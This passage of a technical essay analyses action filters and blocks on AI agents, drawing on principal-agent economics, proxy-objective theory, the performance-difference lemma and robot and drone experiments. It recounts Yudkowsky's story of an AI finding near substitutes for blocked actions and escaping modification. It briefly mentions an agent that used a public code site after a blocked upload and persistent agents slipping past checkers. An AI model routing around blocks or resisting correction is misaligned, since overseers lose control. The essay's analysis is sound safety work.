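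A gap in the permitted actions can also push an agent to learn more before it acts. In Ball and Gao's model, the agent must work to learn the state. If the principal forbids the action the agent would choose as a guess, guessing becomes less attractive, so the agent has more reason to learn the state first. An AI system that can check a file or ask a user before acting is in a similar position, but only if its objective penalizes bad guesses.

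All these results assume that the principal designs the list with the agent's response in mind. A developer who forbids an action because it looks bad in isolation has not considered what the agent will do instead.

### Forbidding acceptable options on purpose

Orders lie on a single scale, so "above 0.8" has a clear meaning. Most of an AI agent's actions are more like separate projects, and the developer often does not know which ones are open to the agent at a given moment. *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2008) studies this kind of problem. Its motivating example is a competition authority that can see the merger a firm proposes but not the mergers the firm could have proposed instead.

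In an invented example, merger A would gain the firm 10 and cost consumers 4, for a total gain of 6. Merger B would gain the firm 5 and consumers 3, for a total of 8. If the authority approves every merger with a positive total, the firm proposes A. If it approves only mergers that leave consumers no worse off, the firm has to propose B, and the total rises from 6 to 8 even though the authority has blocked a merger that was beneficial overall.

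But if B isn't available, the stricter rule leaves nothing, and the total falls from 6 to 0. The rule adds 2 when B is available, so with these figures it raises the average total only if B is available more than 75% of the time.

Armstrong and Vickers prove that the best rule of this kind sets a minimum for the part of the payoff that only the principal cares about, and that this minimum can depend on how much the agent gains. In their model of an agent that has to search for projects, the principal may do better to permit some mildly harmful ones, because an agent with too little to gain stops searching. Over-blocking can therefore be sound policy, but its value depends on what else the agent is likely to find.

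### Effort that moves to other tasks

Delegation models have the agent make one decision, but real agents divide their time among many activities, and a rule about one changes how much they do of the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) set out the standard model of this. An agent splits its attention among several tasks, and the burden on it depends only on the total attention it gives. The principal can measure only some of the tasks.

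Their best-known example is a school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores. Teaching basic skills raises the scores, but encouraging curiosity does not. If an hour of either takes the same effort, a bonus for scores leads teachers to spend less time on curiosity and more on basic skills. They prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract is a flat wage. The proof assumes that people are willing to do a certain amount of work without extra pay, and to divide it as the employer asks.

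Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) apply the result to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. A developer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but it is hard to reward it for making room for other drivers. They suggest weakening the reward for speed so that it doesn't overwhelm the less reliable reward for cooperation. The equivalent of a flat wage, removing the reward for speed altogether, is harder to apply to AI, because a system that has learned everything from its reward may have no tendency to do unrewarded work.

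Holmstrom and Milgrom also ask which activities an employer should forbid. Suppose a salesperson earns a commission of $4 an hour for work worth $20 an hour to the firm, and could spend office time on two private activities. Both bring in $30 in the first hour. After that, one brings in nothing, while the other brings in $5 an hour for five more hours. The salesperson continues with each activity as long as it pays more than $4 an hour.

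The hour on the first activity produces $30 for both sides combined, instead of $20, so the firm should allow it. The six hours on the second produce $55 instead of $120, so the firm should forbid it. For any given amount of time, the second activity is at least as valuable as the first, so the firm should forbid it only because the salesperson would do too much of it. If the commission rose to $6, the salesperson would stop after an hour and the ban would be unnecessary.

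Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that prohibitions and rewards are substitutes, and that employers should rely on prohibitions most when they can't measure performance well. This is a reasonable defence of blocking AI actions, since developers often can't measure performance well either. But the ban in the example works because all the freed hours go to the firm, which happens because the model assumes an hour of the main task always pays the same. If the firm had only two more hours of selling to offer, some of the freed time would go to other private activities, and whether the firm should forbid one of them would depend on which others it still allowed.

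### Objectives that leave something out

Unlike an employee, whose interests exist before the contract, an AI agent gets its objective from its developers, who leave things out of it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model the effect of these omissions in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world has L attributes that people value, and more of each is better. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The agent maximizes a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes.

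If this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. The proof is short: if any of an omitted attribute were left, the agent could trade a little of it for more of an attribute that counts. This alone need not be a disaster, because the lowest possible level may be tolerable. They prove that the true objective falls below any level one cares to name if two conditions hold:

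- Moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. In formal terms, for every value u, the feasible states worth at least u form a compact set.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Diminishing returns are the usual reason the compactness condition holds, but the proof also assumes that the attributes contribute separately to value and to resource use.

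The paper illustrates the model with a system that recommends content online. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The total value is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The table adds invented starting levels, two possible blocks and the assumption that no attribute can fall below zero.

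| Arrangement | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Best possible | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Proxy maximized, no block | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Revenue capped at 5 | 5 | 8.7 | 0 | 0 | 13.7 |
| Diversity kept at 5 or more | 6.1 | 6.1 | 5 | 0 | 17.2 |

Without a block, the total can rise from 16 to 20 and then fall to 14.1 as the system takes more from the omitted attributes. Capping revenue at its ideal level makes the outcome slightly worse. The system moves the freed resources to engagement, the other attribute in its proxy, and none to diversity or well-being. Protecting diversity directly improves the outcome.

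Even that protection depends on how far the optimization goes. A rule that protects one omitted attribute can increase the damage to another. Suppose the system stops once revenue and engagement reach 6 each. If it has taken equally from diversity and well-being, the two omitted attributes, the total is 19.5. If it has to keep diversity at 5, it takes more from well-being, and the total is 18.7.

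Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that any gain on the proxy is a real gain if the system holds every omitted attribute constant and the proxy weighs the others correctly. This requires a complete list of the omitted attributes, or a way to limit the system's impact without one. Holding attributes constant can also prevent improvement. In the example, diversity and well-being would stay at 7, and the total at 16. They get better results when people also update the objective as the world changes. If at each step the system trades only between the attributes that currently matter most and least, and holds the others fixed, it eventually reaches the best state. This assumes that someone can tell which attributes matter most and least at each step.

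### Nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky described a more pessimistic version of the same problem in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website that collected explanations of AI alignment. If an agent ranks a harmful action highest and its programmers block that action, the agent may instead choose a very similar one that the block doesn't cover.

In his story, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. It behaves well until it becomes capable enough to consider giving people heroin. The programmers penalize that, and it turns to cocaine. They penalize a list of drugs, and it plans to invent a new one. They penalize drugging people by force, and it considers building a separate machine to do it, then paying humans to do it, then advertising heroin to volunteers. After one more penalty, it goes back to helping with household chores, and the problem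 seems solved. Later it becomes too capable for anyone to modify against its will, and finds a way to alter human brains directly.

The argument depends on three conditions. The agent must search for actions by their results, so that whatever made the blocked action attractive also makes similar actions attractive. The domain must offer too many options for anyone to list those similar actions. And the developers must lack an exact definition of what they value. Yudkowsky's counterexample is noughts and crosses, where a programmer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square plays the same role. Under these conditions, the problem can stay hidden because each patch works until the agent can think of more options. Good behaviour after a patch is therefore weak evidence about how a more capable successor will behave.

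A commenter on the page accepts the reasoning but doubts its importance. The commenter argues that a system that maximizes a stated goal subject to a list of exceptions is so clearly unworkable that sensible developers will build something else. Yudkowsky replies that he expects some part of an advanced agent's design to pick the highest-scoring option from a rich set, whatever its developers call it.

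The commenter's objection to the story is partly valid, since current language models do not maximize a single written formula. It is a weaker objection to the mechanism, which requires only an agent that keeps looking for ways to finish a task. For example, the Anthropic agent did not need an overarching goal to turn to a public code-sharing site after an internal upload failed.

### When the substitute is milder

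A common reply is that the next-best option is usually less harmful than the blocked one, and there are good reasons to expect this. Developers tend to block the worst actions they have seen, so an action picked from the rest is likely to be closer to average in harm. The substitute also scores lower on the agent's objective, and the agent may give up if no remaining option is worth the effort.

Blocking an action can increase the average harm even when the agent's substitute is usually milder, because the occasional worse substitute may be much worse. Suppose the blocked action does 10 units of harm, and the agent's substitute does 2 units nine times out of ten and 90 units the tenth time. The substitutes then do 10.8 units of harm on average. A developer has to estimate the harm of each likely substitute, weight it by how often the agent would choose it, and add the value of any useful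 work that the block prevents.

The effect of blocking a harmful action depends largely on whether the harm was part of what made the action attractive. Suppose a coding agent frees disk space by deleting a folder that happens to contain the user's photographs. The agent's objective didn't favour deleting photographs over other files, so if a block protects that folder, the agent will probably delete something less valuable. Heroin, however, scores well on a crude measure of happiness because of the same effect on the brain that makes it dangerous. Blocking heroin leaves this fault in the objective, and anything else that scores as well through the same effect is likely to be dangerous too.

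The effect of a block also depends on which options remain. If harm increases along a scale and the block covers everything beyond a certain point, as the cap on orders did, the agent can only move to a safer option. If options more harmful than the blocked ones remain open, some substitutes will be worse. When options do not lie on a scale, the relevant test, as in the merger example, is how likely the agent is to have an acceptable alternative.

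A persistent agent also tends to find its checker's mistakes. If the checker misses 10% of harmful variants at random, an agent that tries five has a 41% chance of getting at least one through. That variant may do no more harm than the original, but it has already escaped notice once, so people may take longer to discover and correct it.

Yudkowsky recommends that developers list what an agent may do instead of what it may not. Such a list excludes options on the far side of the scale and neighbouring options that nobody has examined. But like the strict caps in the shop example, a list that is too short stops the agent from using its knowledge as well as from acting on its bias. At a cap of 0.5, the shop would have done better with no rule.

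## Theory of sequential decisions: what a filter does over many steps

The delegation models treat each decision separately. The shop's system places an order, the shop bears the loss, and the next order is unaffected. But each action a robot takes changes the situation in which it chooses the next one. A filter that replaces one action therefore also changes which situations follow, and the policy may handle those badly.

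### States, transitions and long-run harm

The usual model of linked decisions is a *Markov decision process*. It combines the states, actions, rewards and discount factor γ introduced earlier with transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

The same model can measure harm. If a cost c, the harm at each step, takes the place of the reward, the total expected harm of a policy is

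H(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) sets the cost to 1 when the system first enters an unsafe state, such as a fall, and to 0 at all other times. When γ is very close to 1, H(π) is then almost exactly the probability that the system ever fails.

Here Q(s, a) stands for *long-run harm* instead of long-run value. It is the total expected harm if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its original policy.

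### The performance-difference lemma

Suppose a developer adds a filter to a policy π. In each state s, the policy proposes an action a and the system executes an action a′, which is the same as a unless the filter intervenes. Write π′ for the policy and filter combined. The *performance-difference lemma*, which Kakade and Langford (2002) proved in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, gives the exact change in total harm:

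H(π′) − H(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The average runs over the states the filtered system visits, with less weight on later visits. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the effective number of steps, for example 100 when γ is 0.99. Kakade and Langford stated the lemma for rewards and compared each action with the policy's average. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) gives the equivalent form used here, which compares the two policies' actions directly.

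A filter lowers total harm only if its substitute actions lead to less long-run harm than the actions they replace, averaged over the states the filtered system visits. Steps where the filter does not intervene contribute nothing to the change in total harm.

The lemma follows from comparing filters that switch off after different numbers of steps. If a filter runs for one step longer, the system executes a′ instead of a at that step and then continues under the original policy. This changes the harm by Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a), discounted for the delay. Adding up these changes, from a filter that never runs to one that always runs, gives the total change in harm. The states in this sum are those of the filtered system, because the filter has run at every earlier step.

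Long-run harm includes everything that happens after the substitute action, and the average includes states that the system reaches only because of earlier substitutes. A one-step check measures neither, because it compares only the immediate danger of two actions.

Testing a planned filter on logs from the unfiltered system has a similar weakness. The logs show how often the filter would have intervened, but not which states the system would have reached as a result. Kakade and Langford use the term "measure mismatch" for this kind of difference between the states that two policies visit.

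The mismatch matters less if the new policy acts rarely. Kakade and Langford show that if it chooses the action on a random share α of steps, an average over the *old* policy's states predicts the change in total value, with an error that grows only in proportion to α². A developer could therefore start by enforcing a block on a random 1% of steps. They would still need to know the long-run harm of each substitute, but mostly in states the logs already cover. The economists' argument for small reforms has the same form.

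### A block that doubles the risk of a collision

An invented delivery robot has learned to cross a road in one fast step, with a 1% risk of a collision. Its developers block the fast crossing. The filter's substitute takes the robot to the middle of the road, where the risk is 0.2% per step. The robot never stopped there in training, and its policy moves on to the far side in only one step in ten. Let r be the total risk from the middle of the road:

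r = 0.002 + 0.998 × 0.9 × r

The first term is the risk in the current step. The second covers the case where the robot survives the step, stays where it is and faces the same risk again. The solution is r = 1.96%.

| Arrangement | Risk in the first step | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| No block | 1% | 1% |
| Block, policy unchanged | 0.2% | 1.96% |
| Block, policy retrained to move on at once | 0.2% | 0.2% |

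Blocking the fast crossing nearly doubles the risk under the robot's old policy and cuts it by four fifths under the new one. A one-step check gives the same result under both policies, that the substitute is five times safer than the fast crossing.

The lemma gives the same totals. Without discounting, it adds up the differences at each step. At the kerb, the filter replaces an action with a long-run harm of 1% by one with a long-run harm of 1.96%, which adds 0.96 percentage points. Retraining then changes the action in the middle of the road to moving on at once, which has a long-run harm of 0.2% instead of 1.96%. This removes 1.76 points. Together, the two changes lower the total by 0.8 points, from 1% to 0.2%.

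With the old policy, the block would help if the robot moved on in more than about one step in five. The filter's safety therefore depends on how the policy behaves in a place it never encountered in training.

Looking further ahead solves the problem only if the check looks far enough. A six-step simulation from the middle of the road gives a risk of 0.93%, which still seems better than the fast crossing, while a seven-step simulation gives 1.04%. The simulation also has to include the robot's real hesitation, since one that assumes a sensible robot gives 0.2%. Heavy discounting has the same effect as a short simulation. With γ at 0.8, the long-run harm of stopping in the road is 0.71%, so the block appears to help.

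### Situations outside the training data

The robot hesitates because of *distribution shift*, which occurs when a system meets situations that were rare or absent in its training. The shift often comes from a change in the world, but here the filter causes it by leading the policy into states it used to avoid.

The best-known result on how such errors grow comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Suppose the program picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that over T steps the program's total penalty can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. This excess grows quadratically, so it can be a hundred times as large in a task ten times as long. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A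 Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, add that the bound is tight, meaning that in some tasks the penalty does grow this fast.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple derivation of how losses grow with task length. If a system errs with probability ε at each step, its first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If it never recovers, it wastes the remaining T − t + 1 steps of a T-step task. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a 10-step task loses 0.055 steps on average and a 100-step task loses 4.9, 89 times as many. A system that recovered after each bad step would lose only about 0.01 steps in the shorter task and 0.1 in the longer one.

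The theorem compares two policies regardless of why they differ, so it also applies to a filter, with the original policy as the expert and the filtered policy as the copy. If the original policy always proposes the same action in the same state, and the filter would intervene on a share ε of its steps, the filter can add up to T²ε to the total harm. This is a worst case, and a good filter reduces harm, but the bound makes a low intervention rate weak evidence that a filter is harmless in a long task.

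How much extra cost builds up depends largely on whether the policy can recover from a wrong action. Ross and colleagues prove a second bound, uTε, where T is the length of the task and ε is the copy's error rate in the states it visits itself. The term u is the most that a single wrong action can add to later costs if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. For a filter, u is small if the original policy copes well after a substitute action.

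Ross and colleagues also propose a training method that lets the copy act, asks the expert what to do in the states the copy reaches, and retrains the copy on the answers. Some mistakes are impossible to repair, and u can then be as large as T, which makes the second bound no better than the first. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* confirms that, in the worst case, consulting the expert in this way does no better than plain copying.

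In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested a filter on a real robot arm controlled by models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle in its direct path. Without the filter, it hit the obstacle in every trial. The filter changed each movement by the smallest amount that would avoid contact, and this ended the collisions.

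The filter also took the arm to positions that the demonstrations had barely covered. Without the filter, the arm running the model π0.5 finished the sponge task in 30% of trials and the drawer task in 45%, colliding each time. With the filter, it finished each task in 5% of trials. With GR00T N1.5, success in the drawer task fell from 70% to 40% when the filter was added, but success in the sponge task rose from 35% to 40%. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the increase in the sponge task is only one more success.

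The researchers then trained the models on demonstrations that reached the goal by curved and offset paths. They used no more demonstrations than before, and none involved the filter or an obstacle in the way. With the filter on, the arm now finished the tasks in 65% to 75% of trials. With the filter off, π0.5 avoided the obstacle in only 80% of sponge trials, so the filter was still needed after the varied training.

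The post-hoc filter was better than no block if a collision counts as a failure, because it raised safe success from zero to between 5% and 40%. It still did worse than a better-prepared policy.

### A filter that checks long-run harm

Wagener and colleagues use the performance-difference lemma to design a filter with a safety guarantee for any policy, including one that never met the filter in training. Their filter needs a *backup policy*, which is a complete rule for keeping the system safe and not just a single substitute action. For each proposed action, the filter compares two probabilities of eventual failure:

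- the probability if the agent takes the proposed action and the backup policy controls everything afterwards
- the probability if the backup policy takes control immediately.

If the first exceeds the second by more than a chosen tolerance, the backup policy acts instead. If the tolerance is zero and the probabilities are exact, no executed action is worse than the backup's own choice. Every term in the lemma is then zero or negative, so the filtered system is at least as safe as the backup policy alone.

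This would fix the road crossing without retraining. Suppose the backup policy goes to the middle of the road and then moves on at once, with a total risk of 0.2%. The filter blocks the fast crossing because its risk is 1%. When the untrained policy then proposes to wait in the middle, the filter blocks that too, because waiting one step before moving on has a risk of 0.4%, compared with 0.2% for moving on now. The original filter did not block the wait. With both actions blocked, the total risk is 0.2%.

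A small tolerance for added risk can undo the filter's benefit. With a tolerance of 0.25 percentage points, the filter still blocks the fast crossing but allows a wait, which adds only 0.2 points. It allows the next wait for the same reason, and the total risk returns to 1.96%. The general bound of Wagener and colleagues divides the tolerance and the errors in the estimated probabilities by 1 − γ. With γ at 0.99, an error of 0.1 points per step can add 10 points to the probability of failure.

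The guarantee also compares the filtered system with the backup policy, not with the unfiltered system. A skilled policy may begin a manoeuvre that it could finish safely but the backup policy could not. The filter would stop the manoeuvre, which could be more dangerous than having no filter.

### Training inside a least-restrictive filter

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Donggeon David Oh and three colleagues, addresses performance as well as safety. The analysis begins with the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure for ever, with certainty. In such a state, an action counts as safe if it is certain to lead to another state in the set. A least-restrictive filter, which the paper also calls a perfect filter, meets two conditions:

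- It always executes a safe action.
- It leaves every safe action unchanged.

The agent then trains in an environment that has the filter built in. It can propose any action and needs no information about the filter. Oh and colleagues prove three claims. First, the system never fails, during training or afterwards, whatever the policy proposes. Second, a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place, as long as its usual conditions still hold. Third, if a policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment, then deploying it with the same filter gives a return within ε of that of the best policy that never fails.

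The third claim follows from the filter's two conditions. The filter executes only safe actions, and it leaves safe proposals unchanged, so the agent can still take any safe action by proposing it. In every state, the best result over all proposals is therefore the same as the best result over all safe actions.

The proof rests on four assumptions:

- The set of safe states is not empty, and it meets some technical conditions.
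- Every training episode starts in a safe state.
- The transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- A least-restrictive filter exists, and it does not change over time.

The definition of safety is also very strict, since it requires certainty that the system will never fail. Oh and colleagues chose it because other methods limit only the average amount of harm, and so allow rare catastrophes. But in the road example every way of crossing carries some risk, so the only safe states are on the pavement. A least-restrictive filter would keep the robot there for ever, and the best safe policy would make no deliveries. The theorem shows that training with the filter loses nothing compared with the best policy that never fails, but it doesn't show that this policy is useful.

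### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated two-wheel-drive car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of test environments. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without hitting four pillars or crossing a wall. In the Circle task, it earned more reward for driving fast along a circle and again had to stay inside a wall.

They trained two approximations of a least-restrictive filter, because exact methods do not work beyond about six continuous state variables and these tasks have 40 or more. The *value-based* filter used a neural network to estimate whether a situation was safe. The *rollout-based* filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy, and allowed the action if the car would come almost to a stop without an accident. They compared training under each filter with two methods that had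 no filter. One was soft actor-critic, an ordinary learning algorithm, with episodes that ended at any violation. The other was constrained policy optimization, which sets a limit on expected harm.

Over five training runs per method, the rollout-based filter allowed no violations in either task. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either unfiltered method. In the Goal task, the filtered agents matched the final return of soft actor-critic, and constrained policy optimization reached the same level only after much longer training. In the Circle task, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and ended with the highest return.

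A perfect optimizer could not gain from having fewer options, so the higher return in the Circle task implies that unfiltered training had not found the best policy. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter kept the agent from wasting experience on crashes. The effect was much smaller in the Goal task, where a direct route often avoids the obstacles anyway.

These results support training with a filter, even one that is only approximately least-restrictive. They are less informative about adding a filter after training, because no agent in the comparison was trained without a filter and then given one. The tasks also suit the rollout-based filter unusually well because a stationary car is always safe in them, whereas a delivery robot can be unsafe when it stops in the road or on a curb ramp.

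### Filters added later, and filters that make mistakes

The first of the three claims also applies to a least-restrictive filter added after training, so the road-crossing result cannot happen with such a filter. The third claim does not apply to a policy trained without the filter. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a policy kept proposing unsafe actions, the filter kept overriding them, and the system oscillated.

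A filter that is too strict but otherwise reliable lowers the best performance an agent can achieve. Wagener and colleagues bound the loss for agents trained with their method, in terms of how likely the best policy would be to trigger the filter. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. A 1% chance that the best policy would trigger the filter then reduces the return by at most 2 points, plus any shortfall from training.

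A filter that allows some unsafe actions also loses the safety guarantee. *FAITH* acknowledges that this applies to its own learned filter, which only approximates the ideal filter in its proof. The proof therefore does not cover the controller that the robot runs.

Such a filter can increase the failures it is meant to prevent. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports tests of several learned filters on two policies. One filter cut the failure rate from 41% to 30% for a policy that had learned by trial and error. For a policy that had learned from 200 safe demonstrations, the same filter raised the failure rate from 44% to 51%, while a different filter lowered it to 38%. The difference between the policies may arise because one that has seen only safe demonstrations has had little chance to learn how to recover from an intervention,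 but these tests do not isolate the cause.

The theorem of Oh and colleagues also assumes that the environment does not adapt to the agent. As Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Turning Safety into Competence*, it therefore does not carry over directly to contests, where each player's results depend on the other's strategy. They prove a version for two players who both have least-restrictive filters and take only safe actions. If the two reach an equilibrium in the filtered game, neither can do better by switching to another safe policy. As before, the same filters must operate in training and in deployment. If the opponent takes unsafe actions, the filter still protects its own player, because its safe set accounts for any move the opponent can make, but the result about performance no longer applies.

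## Experiments with filtered robots and aircraft

Experiments with drones and robots have repeatedly found that adding a filter after training makes a policy worse at its task. There is less evidence that it also makes the machine less safe. Many filters prevent the violations they target, and researchers seldom measure any other harm.

### A drone that had never met its filter

The most direct comparison is in *Safety Filtering While Training* by Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024). They trained a simulated Crazyflie, a small drone with four rotors, to follow a point moving along a figure-eight. Each flight lasted 5 seconds, or 250 steps. The reward at each step was e^(−2d²), where d was the drone's distance from the point in metres. This gave 0.14 at a distance of one metre and a maximum of 1 exactly on the point, so the highest possible return over the 250 steps was 250.

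The filter used a model of the drone to check each set of proposed rotor thrusts. It let the thrusts through if the drone could still reach a safe region within the next 20 steps without breaking its limits on position, speed and tilt. Otherwise it changed the thrusts as little as needed to meet that condition. The position limits were 5% tighter than the figure-eight path, so no drone could follow the whole path and stay within them.

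The researchers trained some policies with the filter and some without, then tested every policy with and without it. When they trained with the filter, they also started each flight from a safe state and penalized each correction the filter made. Jerkiness in the table measures how fast the commands to the rotors changed.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Jerkiness with filter |
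|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| No filter, small penalty for breaking limits | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 |
| Filter, moderate penalty for corrections | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
| Filter, penalty ten times as large | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |

Adding the filter to a policy trained without it lowered the return by 21.9 points, or about 10%. Training with the filter recovered 13.9 of those points, so at least that much of the loss arose because the policy was not suited to the filter. Some of the remaining 8 points were lost because the limits themselves cut off the ends of the path.

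The filter did improve safety, however. Every policy broke the limits during the tests when it ran without the filter, and none did with it. A developer who cares about the limits would therefore prefer adding the filter after training to having no filter, and would prefer training with the filter to either.

The second row of the table complicates the case for training with the filter. This policy was trained without the filter but lost a little reward whenever it broke a limit. That penalty alone recovered 10.1 points, so much of the mismatch came from training without any penalty for breaking the limits. A developer who knows the limits before training can add this penalty even if the filter hasn't been built yet.

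The averages come from five training runs per method, each tested from the same 100 starting points. Individual results had a standard deviation of 14 to 17 points, about the size of the gap between 200.2 and 214.1. The gap may be more reliable than this suggests, because every policy faced the same starting points, but the paper does not report the difference for each starting point.

The gap was clearer on a real Crazyflie drone. Each policy made five flights with the filter on, flying a figure-eight twice in 15 seconds. The maximum possible return was 375. The policy trained without the filter averaged 263.5 and the one trained with it averaged 316.1, and each policy's returns varied by only a few points. Again, a policy trained without the filter but penalised for breaking limits did nearly as well, averaging 311.7. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest that the gap was larger than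 in simulation because the filter was more cautious on the real drone, which took the policy further from its training conditions.

The paper reports no returns for real flights without a filter. These flights therefore support preparing a policy for its filter, but they do not show whether the drone performed worse with the filter than it would have without one.

The experiments also show how much a hand-built filter depends on its model. The model's largest prediction error was about six times as large on the real drone as in the simulator. The researchers set the filter's safety margin at less than half that error because they regarded the biggest errors as outliers. They also let the filter relax its limits slightly when it couldn't find an action that met them all. Both choices made the filter usable, but the mathematical guarantee no longer covers every error the drone might encounter.

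### Chattering

The drone flew jerkily because the policy kept steering it towards a limit and the filter kept pushing it back. Once the drone was clear of the limit, the filter let the policy's commands through, and the policy steered towards the limit again. Engineers call this oscillation *chattering*.

An earlier paper by the same researchers examined it on a real Crazyflie. As Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, explain, the usual filter picks the executed action u that minimizes

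‖π(x) − u‖²

where π(x) is the action the policy proposes in the current state x. This makes the current correction as small as possible, even if it leads to a series of larger ones. The filter may let the drone fly right up to the limit and then have to correct it sharply.

Their alternative minimizes the sum of the corrections over the next M steps:

Σ w(j) ‖π(xⱼ) − uⱼ‖²

Here xⱼ is the predicted state j steps ahead, uⱼ is the action the filter plans for that step, and the weights w(j) can make later corrections count for less. To estimate what the policy will propose in future states, the filter runs the policy on its model of the drone. With M = 10 and no retraining of the policy, the average oscillation near the limit shrank from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm. Changing only the filter, so that it takes the policy's future behaviour into account, can therefore repair part of the mismatch.

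Chattering wastes time and energy, and it may also threaten safety. A filter's guarantee depends on the model's errors staying below some bound. Engineers usually estimate that bound from ordinary flights, but rapid reversals of the controls can produce larger errors. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that corrections meant to keep a drone within a limit could therefore push it past that limit.

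Penalizing every rapid change in the commands could also suppress chattering, but the researchers reject this as a general solution because the filter would then smooth out even safe quick movements.

Repeated corrections are riskier for a robot that has to balance. In *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026) studied humanoid robots whose policies copy a reference motion, such as a human operator's movements. In one simulated example, they added a filter to a policy trained without one. After the filter had kept the robot's torso away from an obstacle, the robot bent sharply forward and raised a knee, which it did not do without the filter. While the robot was recovering, its hand reached a second limit, and the filter began to alter the movements that would have restored its posture.

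This filter was already designed to disturb the robot's posture and ground contact as little as possible at each instant. Like other one-step checks, it did not ensure that the policy would respond well a moment later.

Mohnot and colleagues identify two further sources of conflict. The policy's objective may reward it for reaching a place that the filter forbids, so it keeps proposing actions that lead there. The policy may also lack the information it needs to avoid the conflict. For example, a ball might hang just to the left or right of the robot hand's path. If the policy receives no data about the ball, it proposes the same movement in both cases and cannot steer round the ball before the filter intervenes.

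They then tested a Unitree G1 humanoid reaching towards a ball. One version of its policy had received extra training with the filter switched on, but it still oscillated violently and knocked the ball, and an operator had to stop five of its ten trials. Another version had also received data about the nearest limit and a record of the filter's past corrections, and had been penalized for proposing actions that conflicted with the filter. It completed all ten trials, which suggests that training with the filter on was not enough by itself. The first version's contact with the ball was a safety failure as well as a performance failure, but the reference motion led straight into the ball, so a robot with no filter would probably have hit it too.

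A filter can also keep a robot safe by preventing it from doing its task. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a robot that had to lift a bag without spilling the contents. A least-restrictive filter prevented the spill but also stopped the robot from lifting the bag. The paper attributes part of the problem to the filter's training. Such filters often learn to estimate danger from the behaviour of a cautious backup policy, but are then applied to a task policy that visits different states. The task policy was also trained without the filter's corrections, so both face distribution shift.

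### Filtering actions and correcting inputs

A filter also needs accurate information about where the danger is. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) studies delivery drones with faulty satellite positioning. It compares a filter on the policy's actions with a method that corrects only the policy's inputs.

In the simulated airspace, about 65 drones per episode followed fixed routes that crossed and merged. Once a second, each drone could slow down, hold its speed or speed up. Two drones had a near-collision if they came within 100 metres of each other. The policy had trained with accurate positions, and near-collisions were very rare under that condition.

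For the tests, the researchers mixed each drone's true state with a false one:

reported state = (1 − R) × true state + R × false state

R runs from 0, for no degradation in positioning, to 1, for the worst. The false state could differ from the true one by up to 60 metres along each axis and 2 metres per second in speed. The simulation used the errors that best hid the danger, for instance by making approaching drones appear further apart. Such errors are harsher than the random ones that tall buildings cause, and closer to a deliberate attack.

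Both methods first calculated the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the reported positions. The action filter checked the policy's proposed action against that situation and replaced the action if it failed a safety rule. The other method, *observation filtering*, gave the policy the worst-case positions as input and carried out whatever action it chose, so the policy decided how to respond to the danger.

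Action filtering did not measurably improve safety in the main tests. The filter was set to assume different amounts of positioning error, and at every setting tested the number of near-collisions was statistically indistinguishable from the number with no filter. At most settings the filter changed relatively few actions. At the most cautious setting it overrode almost every action when positioning was good, and this did not help either. The filter could nearly always find an action that met its rule, so a shortage of permitted actions was not the problem.

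The rule itself gives a clue to the cause. If one drone is flying directly towards another, the rule scores their safety as

h = distance² − 100² − α × distance × closing speed

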